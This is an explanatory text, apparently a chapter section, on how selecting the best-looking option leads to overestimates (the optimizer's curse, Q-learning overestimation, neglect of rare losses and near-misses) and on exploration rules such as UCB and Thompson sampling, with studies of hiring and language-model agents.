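| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

This overestimate is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions for things of uncertain value, such as the right to drill for oil. The bidder that most overestimates the value tends to win, and then loses money.

J. Richard Harrison and James March described the same problem in organizations in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984). They argued that decision makers who choose the alternative with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) applied the argument to decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several plans and recommend the plan with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler suggest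 that repeated disappointment may be one reason managers distrust such analyses.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then

pick's estimate − pick's true value ≥ pick's estimate − best's true value ≥ best's estimate − best's true value

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen option. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the average disappointment cannot be negative.

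The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. The next table shows it for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The figures are from 2007, when Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their original simulation that had made the disappointment look much smaller.

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
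|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The problem is also smaller when the options share errors. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so choosing the plan with the higher estimate means overrating it by 5 on average. If the errors instead come from an oil price forecast that both plans rely on, the estimates are too high or too low together, and the chosen plan's estimate is right on average.

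The choice may be sound, but taking the winning estimate at face value is a mistake, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, points out. The post considers a tree of decisions, where the analyst picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations and then adds up the expected benefits. The errors do not cancel across situations. If a hospital picks the better-looking of two equally good drugs for each of 100 groups of patients, its estimate of the whole policy's benefit will be too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations per group.

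### Why a perfect record can be a bad sign

With normally distributed errors, the option with the highest result is overrated but is still the best bet. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) showed in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* that the option with the highest result is not always the best bet. In their model, success makes further success more likely, and the strength of this effect differs between agents. For instance, an early hit may bring a musician attention that sells the next record.

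In an extreme example, half of all agents are able and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half succeed 40% of the time. Each agent makes ten attempts. The attempts are independent for half of each group, and for the rest, the other nine attempts repeat the first result.

| Successes in ten attempts | Share of these agents who are able |
|---|---|
| 7 | 83% |
| 8 | 97% |
| 9 | 99% |
| 10 | 69% |

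An agent with nine successes in ten attempts must have worked where attempts are independent, so its record is strong evidence of ability. But about 92% of perfect records come from agents whose later results just repeated the first, so a perfect record is hardly better evidence than a single success. An employer should therefore prefer a candidate with seven successes to one with ten.

*A normative theory of luck* contrasts this model with two earlier ones by March. In those, expected merit levels off at high levels of success instead of falling, because the very successful are all highly skilled or because they took big risks that paid off.

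Merit can also fall without any such feedback. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, models performance as skill plus noise and repeatedly removes the weakest performers. The survivors' average skill may rise at first and later decline. This happens when luck persists over time and occasionally takes extreme values, because after many rounds only the extremely lucky remain.

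It is less clear how often real top performers fit this pattern. The editorial *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* describes a study in which Liu and Tsay compared academic papers' citations with their merit as rated in a survey of academics. The gap was widest for moderately successful papers. Their explanation is that prestige or a good network can win a mediocre paper many citations, but the highest recognition also requires quality. Extreme success is therefore a reason to suspect luck only where luck alone can produce it.

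### When another trial removes the error

An agent that keeps using the option it picked will usually discover that it overestimated that option. The next payoff is fresh evidence because the agent did not use it to make the choice. If the agent picks the option that looks best among ten equal ones and stays with it, the average overestimate falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 0.77 after one more trial, and to 0.15 after nine more.

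In *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) prove that the sample mean of the chosen option converges to its true average if the number of times the agent tries that option grows without limit. This holds however the choice depends on the data, even if different agents end up with different options.

Some agents can overrate an option forever even if the average number of trials grows without limit. In one of their examples, two options have normally distributed payoffs with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent tries option 1 once. If the payoff is above 1.96 or below −1.96, it switches permanently to option 2. Otherwise, it stays with option 1. Since 95% of agents stay, the average number of trials of option 1 grows without limit. But 2.5% of agents leave after a payoff above 1.96 and overrate option 1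 forever.

Some decisions cannot be repeated. A firm that buys the most promising of ten companies will see that company's later results, but the price it paid already includes the error in its original estimate. A firm may also stop measuring once it has made up its mind, as when it treats a successful pilot project as proof and never checks the later results.

An overestimate can also spread to options the agent has never tried. Suppose a retailer tests ten shop layouts in one branch each and adopts the one with the highest sales in all its branches. Later sales would reveal the overestimate if every branch compared the new layout with the old one. But if the retailer uses the inflated sales figure from the test to plan its next fifty shops, the error will affect many decisions before any result can correct it.

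### How overestimates build up in Q-learning

Q-learning, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, spreads estimates in this way by design. The program estimates the value of each action in each situation, including the rewards that will follow later. After taking an action, it updates the estimate with

new target = reward + γ × highest estimate among the next actions

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The program uses the highest estimate as the value of the next situation, so every update can overestimate that value through the winner's curse.

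Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated its size. They assumed that the estimates come from something like a neural network, which adds an error anywhere between −ε and +ε with equal probability. If n actions are equally good, the highest estimate is too high on average by

c = ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

and the update passes on γ × c. With five actions and ε = 0.1, c is 0.067.

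The error then feeds into the estimates for earlier situations. Suppose every action is truly worth 0 and γ is 0.9. Each estimate includes the average overestimate b from the next one plus a new error c of 0.067, both multiplied by γ. The average overestimate therefore settles where b = 0.9 × (b + 0.067), which gives b = 0.6. This is six times the largest error the network can make in one estimate.

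A constant overestimate of every action would not change which one the program prefers. The trouble is that the program finds its way to a goal by moving to situations with higher values. Each step away from the goal should lower the value by the factor γ, while the overestimate raises it again. If the overestimate is the stronger of the two, situations further from the goal can look better than closer ones. Thrun and Schwartz show that the program should then be expected to fail when

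γ > 1/(1 + c)

In the example, the limit is 0.9375. The requirements are even stricter for long tasks. In one of their worst-case calculations, with five actions, 60 steps and a reward of 1 at the goal, the network's error has to stay below 0.0094.

A test of the theory used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the best method tested, learning failed completely when the discount factor γ was 0.98 or higher. With one of the less successful networks, some estimates were too high by 10 or more, although no action could be worth more than 1. The amount of overestimation depends on the task. Many routes across a room are about equally good, so the largest estimate is likely to be inflated. In a board game there are often only a few good moves, so the error is smaller.

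Trying an overrated action again helps less here than in a simple bandit problem, because the program adds the real reward it sees to its highest estimate for the next situation, which may be inflated too. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive and notes that it can persist throughout training. The section "Corrections to what the agent concludes" explains the estimators that researchers developed to reduce it.

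### Learners that cannot test their own estimates

A program that learns from someone else's records cannot try an action it overrates. Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney studied this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by training pairs of programs on Atari video games. In each pair, the active program chose the moves. The passive program had the same kind of network and learned from the same experience, but never played during training.

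The passive programs usually played much worse. When an active program overrates a move, it tends to make that move and see the result. A passive program can overrate a move that its partner rarely makes, so the records contain little to correct it. Ostrovski and colleagues mainly blamed the combination of a fixed set of data and the way a network generalizes from it, so overestimation is only part of the explanation.

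These experiments isolate the benefit of being able to act. Acting on one's estimates is the main way to correct overestimates, even though the hot stove effect makes it look like a source of error.

### Losses that are too rare to show up

An option can also look too good without any selection, simply because its worst result is rare. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability 0.99 and −200 otherwise. Its true average is

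0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−200) = −1.01

so a learner would do better to refuse it and get nothing. But the chance of seeing no loss in 20 trials is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. All of those learners have a sample mean of exactly 1.

This is not a bias in the technical sense if every learner takes 20 trials, because the average of all their estimates is correct. The 18% who see a loss have a sample mean of −9.05 or lower, and their excessive pessimism balances the optimism of the other 82%. Most learners still overestimate the option, which is how the learners in Denrell's theory can become risk seeking.

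More trials eventually reveal the loss, but a learner needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A learner that continues until the first loss will, on average, make 100 trials and end up 101 worse off. About 13% of learners would gain enough before the first loss to keep the option's average above zero even after it, and a greedy learner in this group would keep choosing the option.

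Comparing several such options makes the mistake almost certain. If a manager tries ten of them 20 times each, the chance that every option produces at least one loss is less than one in 10 million. The manager will therefore nearly always find at least one option with a perfect record, and will prefer it to a safe option that yields 0.5 every time.

People neglect rare events when they learn from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students six choices between two gambles. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The others could sample from each gamble for free, as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted.

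In one problem, the students could accept a sure loss of 3 or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Only 36% of those who read the probabilities took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. In another, they could accept a sure gain of 3 or take a 10% chance of winning 32. This time, 48% of those who read the probabilities took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled. Experience therefore made students neglect rare gains as well as rare losses.

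Small samples explain much of this. The typical student drew only about 15 times for each problem, or seven or eight times per gamble. Someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an event with a probability of 10%. Hertwig and colleagues also found that later draws influenced choices more than earlier ones, which shrinks the effective sample further. Since the draws were free, the students could have avoided most of the error by drawing more times.

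### Near-misses that count as successes

A learner may have information about a rare loss without suffering it. In a near-miss, only chance prevents disaster, as when debris hits a spacecraft but misses the vital parts. An agent that records only the final outcome will count this as a success.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people also tend to overrate options that have been lucky. Participants rated the manager of a space mission much more favourably when luck had saved the mission than when the same decisions had led to failure. In another task, participants decided whether a Mars rover should keep driving despite the risk of a storm. Those who knew of earlier near-misses chose to drive more often than those who did not, although both groups had the same information about the odds.

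Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near-miss makes a danger feel smaller even when people know the probability. The participants knew the odds, so surviving gave them no reason to lower their estimate of the risk, as it sensibly could have if the risk had been unknown. Near-misses could instead improve learning, because they are far more common than disasters and show how disasters might happen, but the agent has to record how close it came to disaster as well as the outcome.

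### AI agents that trust their own wrong answers

Some AI agents store and grade their past answers, then consult similar cases for new tasks. In real use there is often no answer key, so the agent grades itself. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, tested how reliable these grades are on factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers did not judge correctness in exactly the same way for every model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models.

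Lenient grading causes this overrating more than chance does. But the result resembles a lucky option that nobody tests again, because no later payoff corrects the grade and the agent keeps treating the wrong answer as a good example.

To see whether these errors build up, Asadolahi and colleagues had an agent write database queries for the 1,534 questions of a benchmark called BIRD. For each question, the agent looked up the four most similar past cases. The researchers estimated four quantities:

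- With no wrong answers among its trusted memories, the agent would be wrong 32% of the time.
- It approved 76% of its wrong answers.
- It approved 90% of its correct answers.
- Its error rate rose by 3.8 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of trusted memories that were wrong.

Without the last effect, the share of wrong answers among trusted memories would be

(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90) = 28%

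But bad examples cause more errors, and the agent approves many of these too. With this effect included, the model predicts that the share will settle at 45%, and the observed share was 42%. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast of new data would be, because the researchers took the four quantities from the same runs.

The agent still did slightly better with the memory, answering 54.0% of the questions correctly compared with 52.4% without it. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when a program withdrew approval from suspicious answers, such as queries that failed to run or returned nothing. This further improvement was measured in only two runs through the benchmark, with gains of 1.9 and 3.9 points.

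Asking another AI model to check the grades helped little. In the collection of factual answers, regrading by the largest GPT-5.4 model raised the correlation between grades and the truth from 0.22 to 0.32, while checking the answers against retrieved documents raised it to 0.81. Asadolahi and colleagues explain that a second model tends to be wrong about the same answers as the first, whereas documents are a separate source of evidence.

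These agents had no trustworthy record against which to compare a stored answer, unlike the models in Nakayashiki's experiment.

### Revisions promoted after a lucky run

Developers increasingly let one AI agent improve another by rewriting its harness (the instructions, tools and rules around the underlying model). The first agent proposes a change, tests the new version, and keeps it if the score goes up. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied this process with an agent that controls a simulated robot arm. Each test run ends in success or failure, and the same harness can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

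With five runs, one changed outcome moves the score by 20 percentage points, so a revision can win by luck. Suppose a revision lowers the true success rate from 40% to 30%. If all runs are independent, it will still score higher than the original in 25% of comparisons with five runs per version, but in only 6% of those with 100 runs per version.

Wei and colleagues ran the process for 30 rounds with four different numbers of runs per test. They promoted a revision only if it scored strictly higher than the current version on the same cases. They then tested each final version on 100 runs of new tasks, where the original harness had succeeded 51% of the time.

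| Runs per test | Score on the practice tasks | Gain on the practice tasks | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% to 40% | +20 points | −4 points |
| 10 | 30% to 70% | +40 points | +3 points |
| 20 | 40% to 55% | +15 points | 0 points |
| 100 | 41% to 60% | +19 points | +16 points |

The version with the largest gain in practice had almost none on new tasks. Some of its winning score may have been luck, and some revisions may really have helped with the few cases in the test but not elsewhere. The experiment does not separate these two errors, but a larger and more varied set of cases reduces both.

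Only the 16-point gain is clearly larger than chance would produce in 100 runs, and each row comes from a single 30-round process. The exact figures are therefore less certain than the case for larger tests.

Accepting every revision was worse. With 100 runs per test, the score on the practice tasks rose from 42% to 47% by round 5 and then fell to 38% by round 10. With five runs, it fell from 40% to zero within 20 rounds. In the 100-run process with the stricter rule, 22 of the 30 proposed revisions scored no higher than the version they were meant to replace.

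The stricter rule also has a weakness. In the procedure Wei and colleagues set out, a promoted version keeps its winning score. If that score was lucky, a later revision that is truly better may fail to beat it. This may have contributed to the result with five runs per test, where the process promoted a revision in round 3 and then rejected all 27 that followed, although ties were also common with so few runs.

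*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) avoids the problem by retesting the current version in every comparison. Both versions attempt the same 46 tasks four times each, for 184 runs per version. A candidate can still win by luck, but its winning score does not become the standard for the next round.

Testing on new tasks matters for the same reason. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes how developers commonly keep the version with the highest score, measured either on the tasks used for improvement or on a separate set. According to Wei and colleagues, the paper found that reported gains often disappear on separate tasks, or when the methods being compared get the same number of attempts.

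## Corrections to what the agent tries

An agent that has abandoned the best option will discover its mistake only if something makes it try that option again or shows it what result the option would have produced. Better calculations cannot replace results the agent never collected. Exploration rules counter the hot stove effect and incomplete learning, protected trial periods counter the competency trap, and random assignment counters superstitious learning.

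### Three rules that keep exploring

Suppose an agent has followed the greedy rule for 205 rounds, with payoffs of 0 or 1. It has tried option A 200 times, with an average payoff of 0.5, and option B only 5 times, with an average of 0.2. B may be worse, or its first few payoffs may have been unlucky. The agent won't try B again unless A's average drops below 0.2.

The ε-greedy rule makes random trials at a fixed rate. With ε = 0.1, it picks an option at random in a tenth of all rounds, so it tries B in 5% of all rounds. It never stops trying an option completely. If B is worse by 0.3, these trials reduce the average reward by 0.015 per round for as long as the agent continues, so regret grows linearly.

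*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) showed that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds so far. The right rate depends on the gap between the two best options, which the agent usually doesn't know. Halving the assumed gap quadruples the number of random trials. In simulations, a well-tuned version nearly always beat the other rules, but a badly tuned one quickly got much worse.

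The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule doesn't need to know the gap. It gives each option the score

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and chooses the option with the highest score. After 205 rounds, ln t is 5.32, so the scores are

A: 0.5 + √(10.65 / 200) = 0.73

B: 0.2 + √(10.65 / 5) = 1.66

The agent therefore tries B next, even though A's average is more than twice as high. If B's average stays at 0.2, the agent will try B 34 times in a row before its score falls below A's. An agent that had used UCB from the start would have spread these trials out.

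In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a random guess for each option's average from its beliefs about that average, then chooses the option with the highest guess. If the agent initially considered every success rate equally likely, its beliefs about A are now concentrated near 0.5, while its beliefs about B are still spread widely, so it chooses B about 11% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of trying B in the next round |
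|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% |
| ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 | 5% |
| Thompson sampling | about 11% |
| UCB | 100% |

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) also applies the method to problems where trying one option gives information about others. For example, a driver looking for the shortest route learns about every road on the route they take.

### How much regret the rules allow

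Auer and colleagues proved a limit on UCB's regret. Suppose B is worse than A by a gap of Δ. The rule can choose B only if bad luck has made A's score lower than A's true average, good luck has raised B's average far above its true value, or B's bonus is still at least half the gap. For any given number of trials, each kind of luck has a probability of at most 1/t⁴. The bonus is at least half the gap only while

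n ≤ 8 ln t / Δ²

Each trial of B costs Δ, so regret is at most about 8 ln t / Δ. Allowing for luck adds 4.3 × Δ.

With a gap of 0.1, the limit is 737 after 10,000 rounds and 921 after 100,000. An agent stuck on B would lose 1,000 and 10,000 over the same periods. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the best any rule can achieve across problems of this kind.

*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) shows that with N options and T rounds, Thompson sampling's regret grows no faster than √(N × T × ln T), regardless of the gap between the options' average rewards. Increasing T a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, multiplies this limit by about 12.

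These rules prevent permanent lock-in, but the averages are still biased, because Nie and colleagues' theorem applies to all three. An ε-greedy agent can get an unbiased average by counting only its random trials, because their timing doesn't depend on the payoffs, but this discards most of its data. The section "Corrections to what the agent concludes" describes how to reweight the rest.

### A test on job applications

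Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied UCB to choosing which job applicants to interview. An employer learns whether an applicant is good enough to hire only by interviewing them. If it interviews mainly people who resemble past hires, it learns little about anyone else, which can harm the applicants it passes over.

Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a large US company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without an interview, and only about a tenth of the interviews led to a hire. The researchers trained two programs on the outcomes of interviews from the first two years and had them choose among the later applicants. One program used ordinary supervised learning and picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a UCB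 bonus for applicants whose education, work history or other characteristics were unusual in the training data.

| Who chose | Share of those chosen who would be hired | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% |
| UCB | 27% | 24.3% |

Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13% of all applicants. Compared with the recruiters, supervised learning cut their share of interviews by more than half, while UCB more than doubled it. Both programs chose more women than the recruiters did. Even without data on race, ethnicity or gender, UCB selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters.

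The hiring rates for the programs are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues inferred their chances from similar applicants who were interviewed. This would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that aren't in the data. However, the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones. The recruiters therefore don't seem to have been screening out hidden weaknesses.

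The study was not a live trial, so each program could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had interviewed. If UCB selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. This slows learning and keeps the bonuses high for longer than in practice. An applicant also counted as "good" only if the firm made an offer and the applicant accepted, so any bias in the firm's final decisions remains.

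UCB's hiring rate was 5 points lower than supervised learning's, perhaps because UCB was exploring during the 16-month test. Exploration should help more when the first program's data go out of date. In an extension, Li and colleagues simulated changes in the quality of applicants and found that programs that explored learned about these changes more effectively. The exploration bonuses shrink as evidence accumulates, so the larger share of Black and Hispanic interviewees would last only if those applicants did well.

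### Exploration aids for language-model agents

Developers can ask a language model to explore, train it to do so, or let a separate program handle the exploration. Asking has worked poorly in recent tests.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments in tasks such as improving a protein or a chemical reaction. Each model had ten rounds and a total of 30 to 100 experiments, chosen from hundreds or many thousands of possible combinations.

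The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning records, yet they mostly chose combinations close to ones they had already tested. Explicitly telling them to explore changed none of the measures of exploration. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each candidate moved their behaviour about halfway towards that of statistical rules that seek out uncertainty.

Akke and colleagues then removed the list of past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from the data only through the tool. The models explored about as much as Thompson sampling does, but they did not clearly find better candidates. Staying close to past results may be an advantage on some of the tasks, which reward searching near the best result so far.

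Choi and colleagues went further and built a system, MACE, that chooses which other agent a model consults instead of leaving the choice to the model. MACE uses information such as each agent's record and how much its last answer differed from the model's own to predict how useful the agent will be, and adds a UCB bonus for uncertainty. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5 with only a prompt to balance exploration and exploitation consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 cases. MACE spread its choices more evenly and had lower regret than both the prompted models and random choice.

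The experiment also had a trial phase, in which MACE learned on the first half of the questions. It then stopped updating and kept its advantage on the second half. Its settings from one set of questions worked on a new set too. Freezing the settings is riskier when the other agents keep changing.

*OLIVIA* (2026) places a UCB rule between a language model and its actions. It uses UCB rather than Thompson sampling because random draws can make a deployed agent's behaviour harder to diagnose. Running the rule as a program also avoids a problem Chen and colleagues found, in which a model trained to imitate UCB learned a version that could permanently abandon an option.

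Another approach makes the model's own proposals more varied. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random, often rewords the same action or produces an invalid one. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) instead have the model list several different actions, discard those it has already used in the same situation, and choose randomly among the rest, favoring those the model rates most plausible. In a text game about cooking, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 31.4% to 45.5%.

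They also tested a version of DORA on a bandit problem with 500 rounds, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

| Agent | Runs that never chose the best option in the second half | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1.1% | 17.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 25.7 |
| ε-greedy | 23.0% | 45.0 |
| Greedy | 46.5% | 48.5 |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 34.6 |
| Llama with DORA | 0% | 28.7 |

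The figures for Llama come from only 20 runs each, and those for the other rules from 1,000. DORA came close to Thompson sampling, but UCB, which needs no language model, did best. The result for ε-greedy shows that random trials protect an agent only if they are frequent enough. With ε = 0.1 and five options, an agent would have less than a 1% chance of going 250 rounds without trying the best option, so the random trials in this test must have been much rarer.

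### A few optimists can keep a population learning

Banihashem and colleagues show that a minority of optimists can greatly reduce the risk that customers who rely on earlier reviews settle on the worse product. Optimists are drawn to try products with few reviews, and other customers can then use the reviews they leave.

Suppose a share q of customers are optimists with strength η, the width of their plausible range, and the rest behave in any way consistent with that range. After T customers, total regret is at most of the order of

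T × e^(−constant × η) + η/q

The first term is the remaining risk that everyone gets stuck, which is no larger than when all customers are optimists. The second term is the loss from waiting for optimists to arrive. If one customer in 20 is an optimist, this term is 20 times as large as when everyone is, but it does not grow with the number of customers.

A platform or firm may therefore not need to change everyone's behaviour, as long as some people keep trying what others have dismissed and report what they find.

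### Slow learners and newcomers

Organizations can lose this variety by teaching their members too well. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulates an organization with 50 members and a world described by 30 facts, each true or false. Every member begins with a random belief or no opinion about each fact. The organization's official beliefs, called its "code", start out neutral.

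In each period, members have a certain probability of replacing each belief that differs from the code's. Meanwhile, the code moves towards the majority view of the members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, whether or not the shared beliefs are correct.

Across 80 runs per setting, the organization ended up knowing the most when its members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them. A member who adopts the code at once usually becomes better informed, but the code can no longer learn anything from that member. Slow learners keep their own views long enough for the code to pick up the good ones. Groups in which some members adopted the code's view with probability 0.1 and others with probability 0.9 also did better than groups in which every member learned at the mixed group's average rate.

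Turnover can have a similar effect. When members learned quickly, replacing a moderate share of them in each period improved the code. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but a few were right where the code was wrong. When members learned slowly, turnover made the code worse, because people left before the organization had made use of what they knew.

Turnover mattered most in a changing world. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to chance, because members who all agree cannot notice a change. For example, if 80% of their beliefs were correct when they stopped learning, only 54% would be correct 50 periods later. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

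Organizations may also want variety because they compete for first place. Suppose a firm's experiments lower its average performance from 0 to -0.2 but raise the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, while its rivals stay at 0 and 1. The firm's chance of beating a single rival falls from 50% to 46%, but its chance of coming first against 100 rivals rises from 1% to about 4%.

The simulation leaves out several difficulties. Members never observe the world themselves, so nobody can discover a fact that the code and all the members have wrong. The organization can also tell which members know more than the code does, whereas a real firm may promote people who were merely lucky and then learn from the wrong members.

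In *Chasing a Moving Target* (2012), Hart Posen and Daniel Levinthal challenge a common reading of the model. Constant change makes old knowledge less valuable, but it also shortens the useful life of new discoveries. They argue that organizations should therefore sometimes respond to change by exploring less and making better use of what they already know.

### Protected trials for methods that need practice

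The remedy for a competency trap is a protected trial, in which the firm commits in advance to using a new method a set number of times and ignores early losses. One more trial is not enough because the method improves with use. For the same reason, the firm should then judge the method by its latest results rather than its average result.

In the earlier example, the new method overtook the old one on its seventh use, so any shorter trial would have rejected it. But a long trial sacrifices a lot of reward if most new methods are bad. Suppose the old method yields a reward of 60 per use and every new method starts at 30. Good ones approach 100 with practice, while poor ones approach 50 at the same rate. After ten uses the difference is obvious, because good methods yield 73 and poor ones yield 42.

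A ten-use trial of a poor method loses 230 compared with keeping the old one. A good method gains 1,304 over 50 uses, after subtracting its early losses. Trials therefore produce a net gain on average if more than 15% of new methods are good. The firm can raise these odds by watching how fast results improve. The good method's results rise by 7 between its first and second use and the poor one's by 2, although noise could hide this difference in practice.

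An agent whose options don't change with use can also try each one a fixed number of times and then commit to the one that did best. This is simple to organize, but the agent keeps testing clearly bad options until the trial period ends. In the hardest cases its regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with roughly the square root of T for UCB.

### Random assignment against superstition

More trials don't correct a superstitious learner if circumstances change together with the action, as when a firm introduces a new sales method at the start of a boom. If the firm chooses at random which branches get the method, the boom affects branches with and without it equally on average, so the difference in their sales is an estimate of the method's effect.

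Separate coin tosses also let a firm test several changes at once. In the earlier example, a new production method that added 3 to profit looked like a failure because a new sales method subtracted 5 at the same time. If each branch tosses one coin for each change, all four combinations occur.

| | Old sales method | New sales method |
|---|---|---|
| Old production method | 0 | −5 |
| New production method | +3 | −2 |

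Branches with the new production method average 0.5, and those without it average −2.5, so the firm correctly estimates a gain of 3. The same comparison for the sales method gives a loss of 5. A boom would add the same amount to every cell and leave both differences unchanged.

Random assignment doesn't remove noise, so detecting small effects still requires many branches or a long time. It also doesn't help if the branches influence each other, for example by competing for the same customers. But it can expose a false belief that ordinary experience seems to confirm, such as the overconfident manager's low opinion of the team.

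### Learning from results the agent didn't get

Showing people foregone payoffs supplies the missing information without making anyone take a bad option. In the bean game, it led people to learn about good and bad beans equally well, and in the trust experiment it reduced cynicism. A lender, for instance, might find out whether applicants it rejected repaid loans from another bank. This works only if the other bank's terms are comparable. Seeing those outcomes also gives each lender less reason to lend to unusual applicants, since it can wait for others to do so.

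Some results are so rare that no one has seen many of them. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991) that organizations can also learn from events that nearly happened and from hypothetical histories of how things could have gone.

Suppose an airline records 40 near-collisions in 10,000 flights, and investigators judge that one in 50 such incidents would end in a collision. They would then estimate one collision per 12,500 flights. If that is right, there is a 45% chance that the airline had no collisions in those 10,000 flights, and an agent that counted only collisions would then see a perfect record. But the estimate depends heavily on the investigators' judgment, and an airline that wants to believe it is safe may decide that only one in 500 near-collisions would end in a collision.

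### When exploration costs too much

The regret guarantees assume that payoffs stay between fixed limits and that a bad choice doesn't prevent later ones. Neither assumption holds if a trial can kill a patient or bankrupt a firm. Suppose one of two options has a 1% chance of ruin each time it is tried. With ε = 0.1, the ε-greedy rule tries it about 50 times in 1,000 rounds, which gives a 39% chance of ruin. UCB can be even more dangerous at first, because its bonus is largest for options that people have avoided.

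A common way to make exploration safer is to do it in a simulation, where failures do no harm, but an agent cannot discover anything there that the simulation's designers left out. Another is to limit the size of each trial, for example by testing a drug at a low dose or a store layout in one branch, and to set a rule for stopping early. This works well when harm grows with the size of the trial, but less well against rare losses, which a short trial will usually miss.

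Exploration also helps only if enough rounds remain to use what the agent learns, and in the last round new information has no value. For two options whose average rewards differ by 0.1, the upper limit that Auer and colleagues proved for UCB's total loss is higher than the worst possible loss until about round 7,100, so it is uninformative before then. UCB often does much better than this limit, as the 500-round test with Llama suggests, but an agent with only a few rounds left may be right to use the greedy rule.

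If the options change, the rules that do best in a stable world can react very slowly. Suppose A and B keep averages of 0.5 and 0.2. After 10,000 rounds, UCB tries B roughly once every 300 rounds, and after a million rounds, nearly 40,000 rounds pass between trials. If B became the better option, the agent could take a very long time to notice. Random trials at a fixed rate waste rounds when nothing changes, but they would still reach B about once every 20 rounds. An agent can also discard old results, so that its uncertainty and its UCB bonuses grow again.

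Exploration often leaves some people worse off and benefits others. A patient who receives the worse treatment helps later patients, and a customer who tries a bad product helps later customers. Similarly, in March's simulation, slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, while fast learners gained most from it. Members of an organization therefore have little reason to learn slowly, and each would prefer a secure job while others come and go.

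Banihashem and colleagues describe two ways platforms could get customers to explore. A platform can pay people to try a neglected product, or it can recommend the product and hide some earlier reviews. Payment compensates customers for the risk they take. Hiding reviews costs the platform less, but customers then take part in an experiment without knowing everything others have found.

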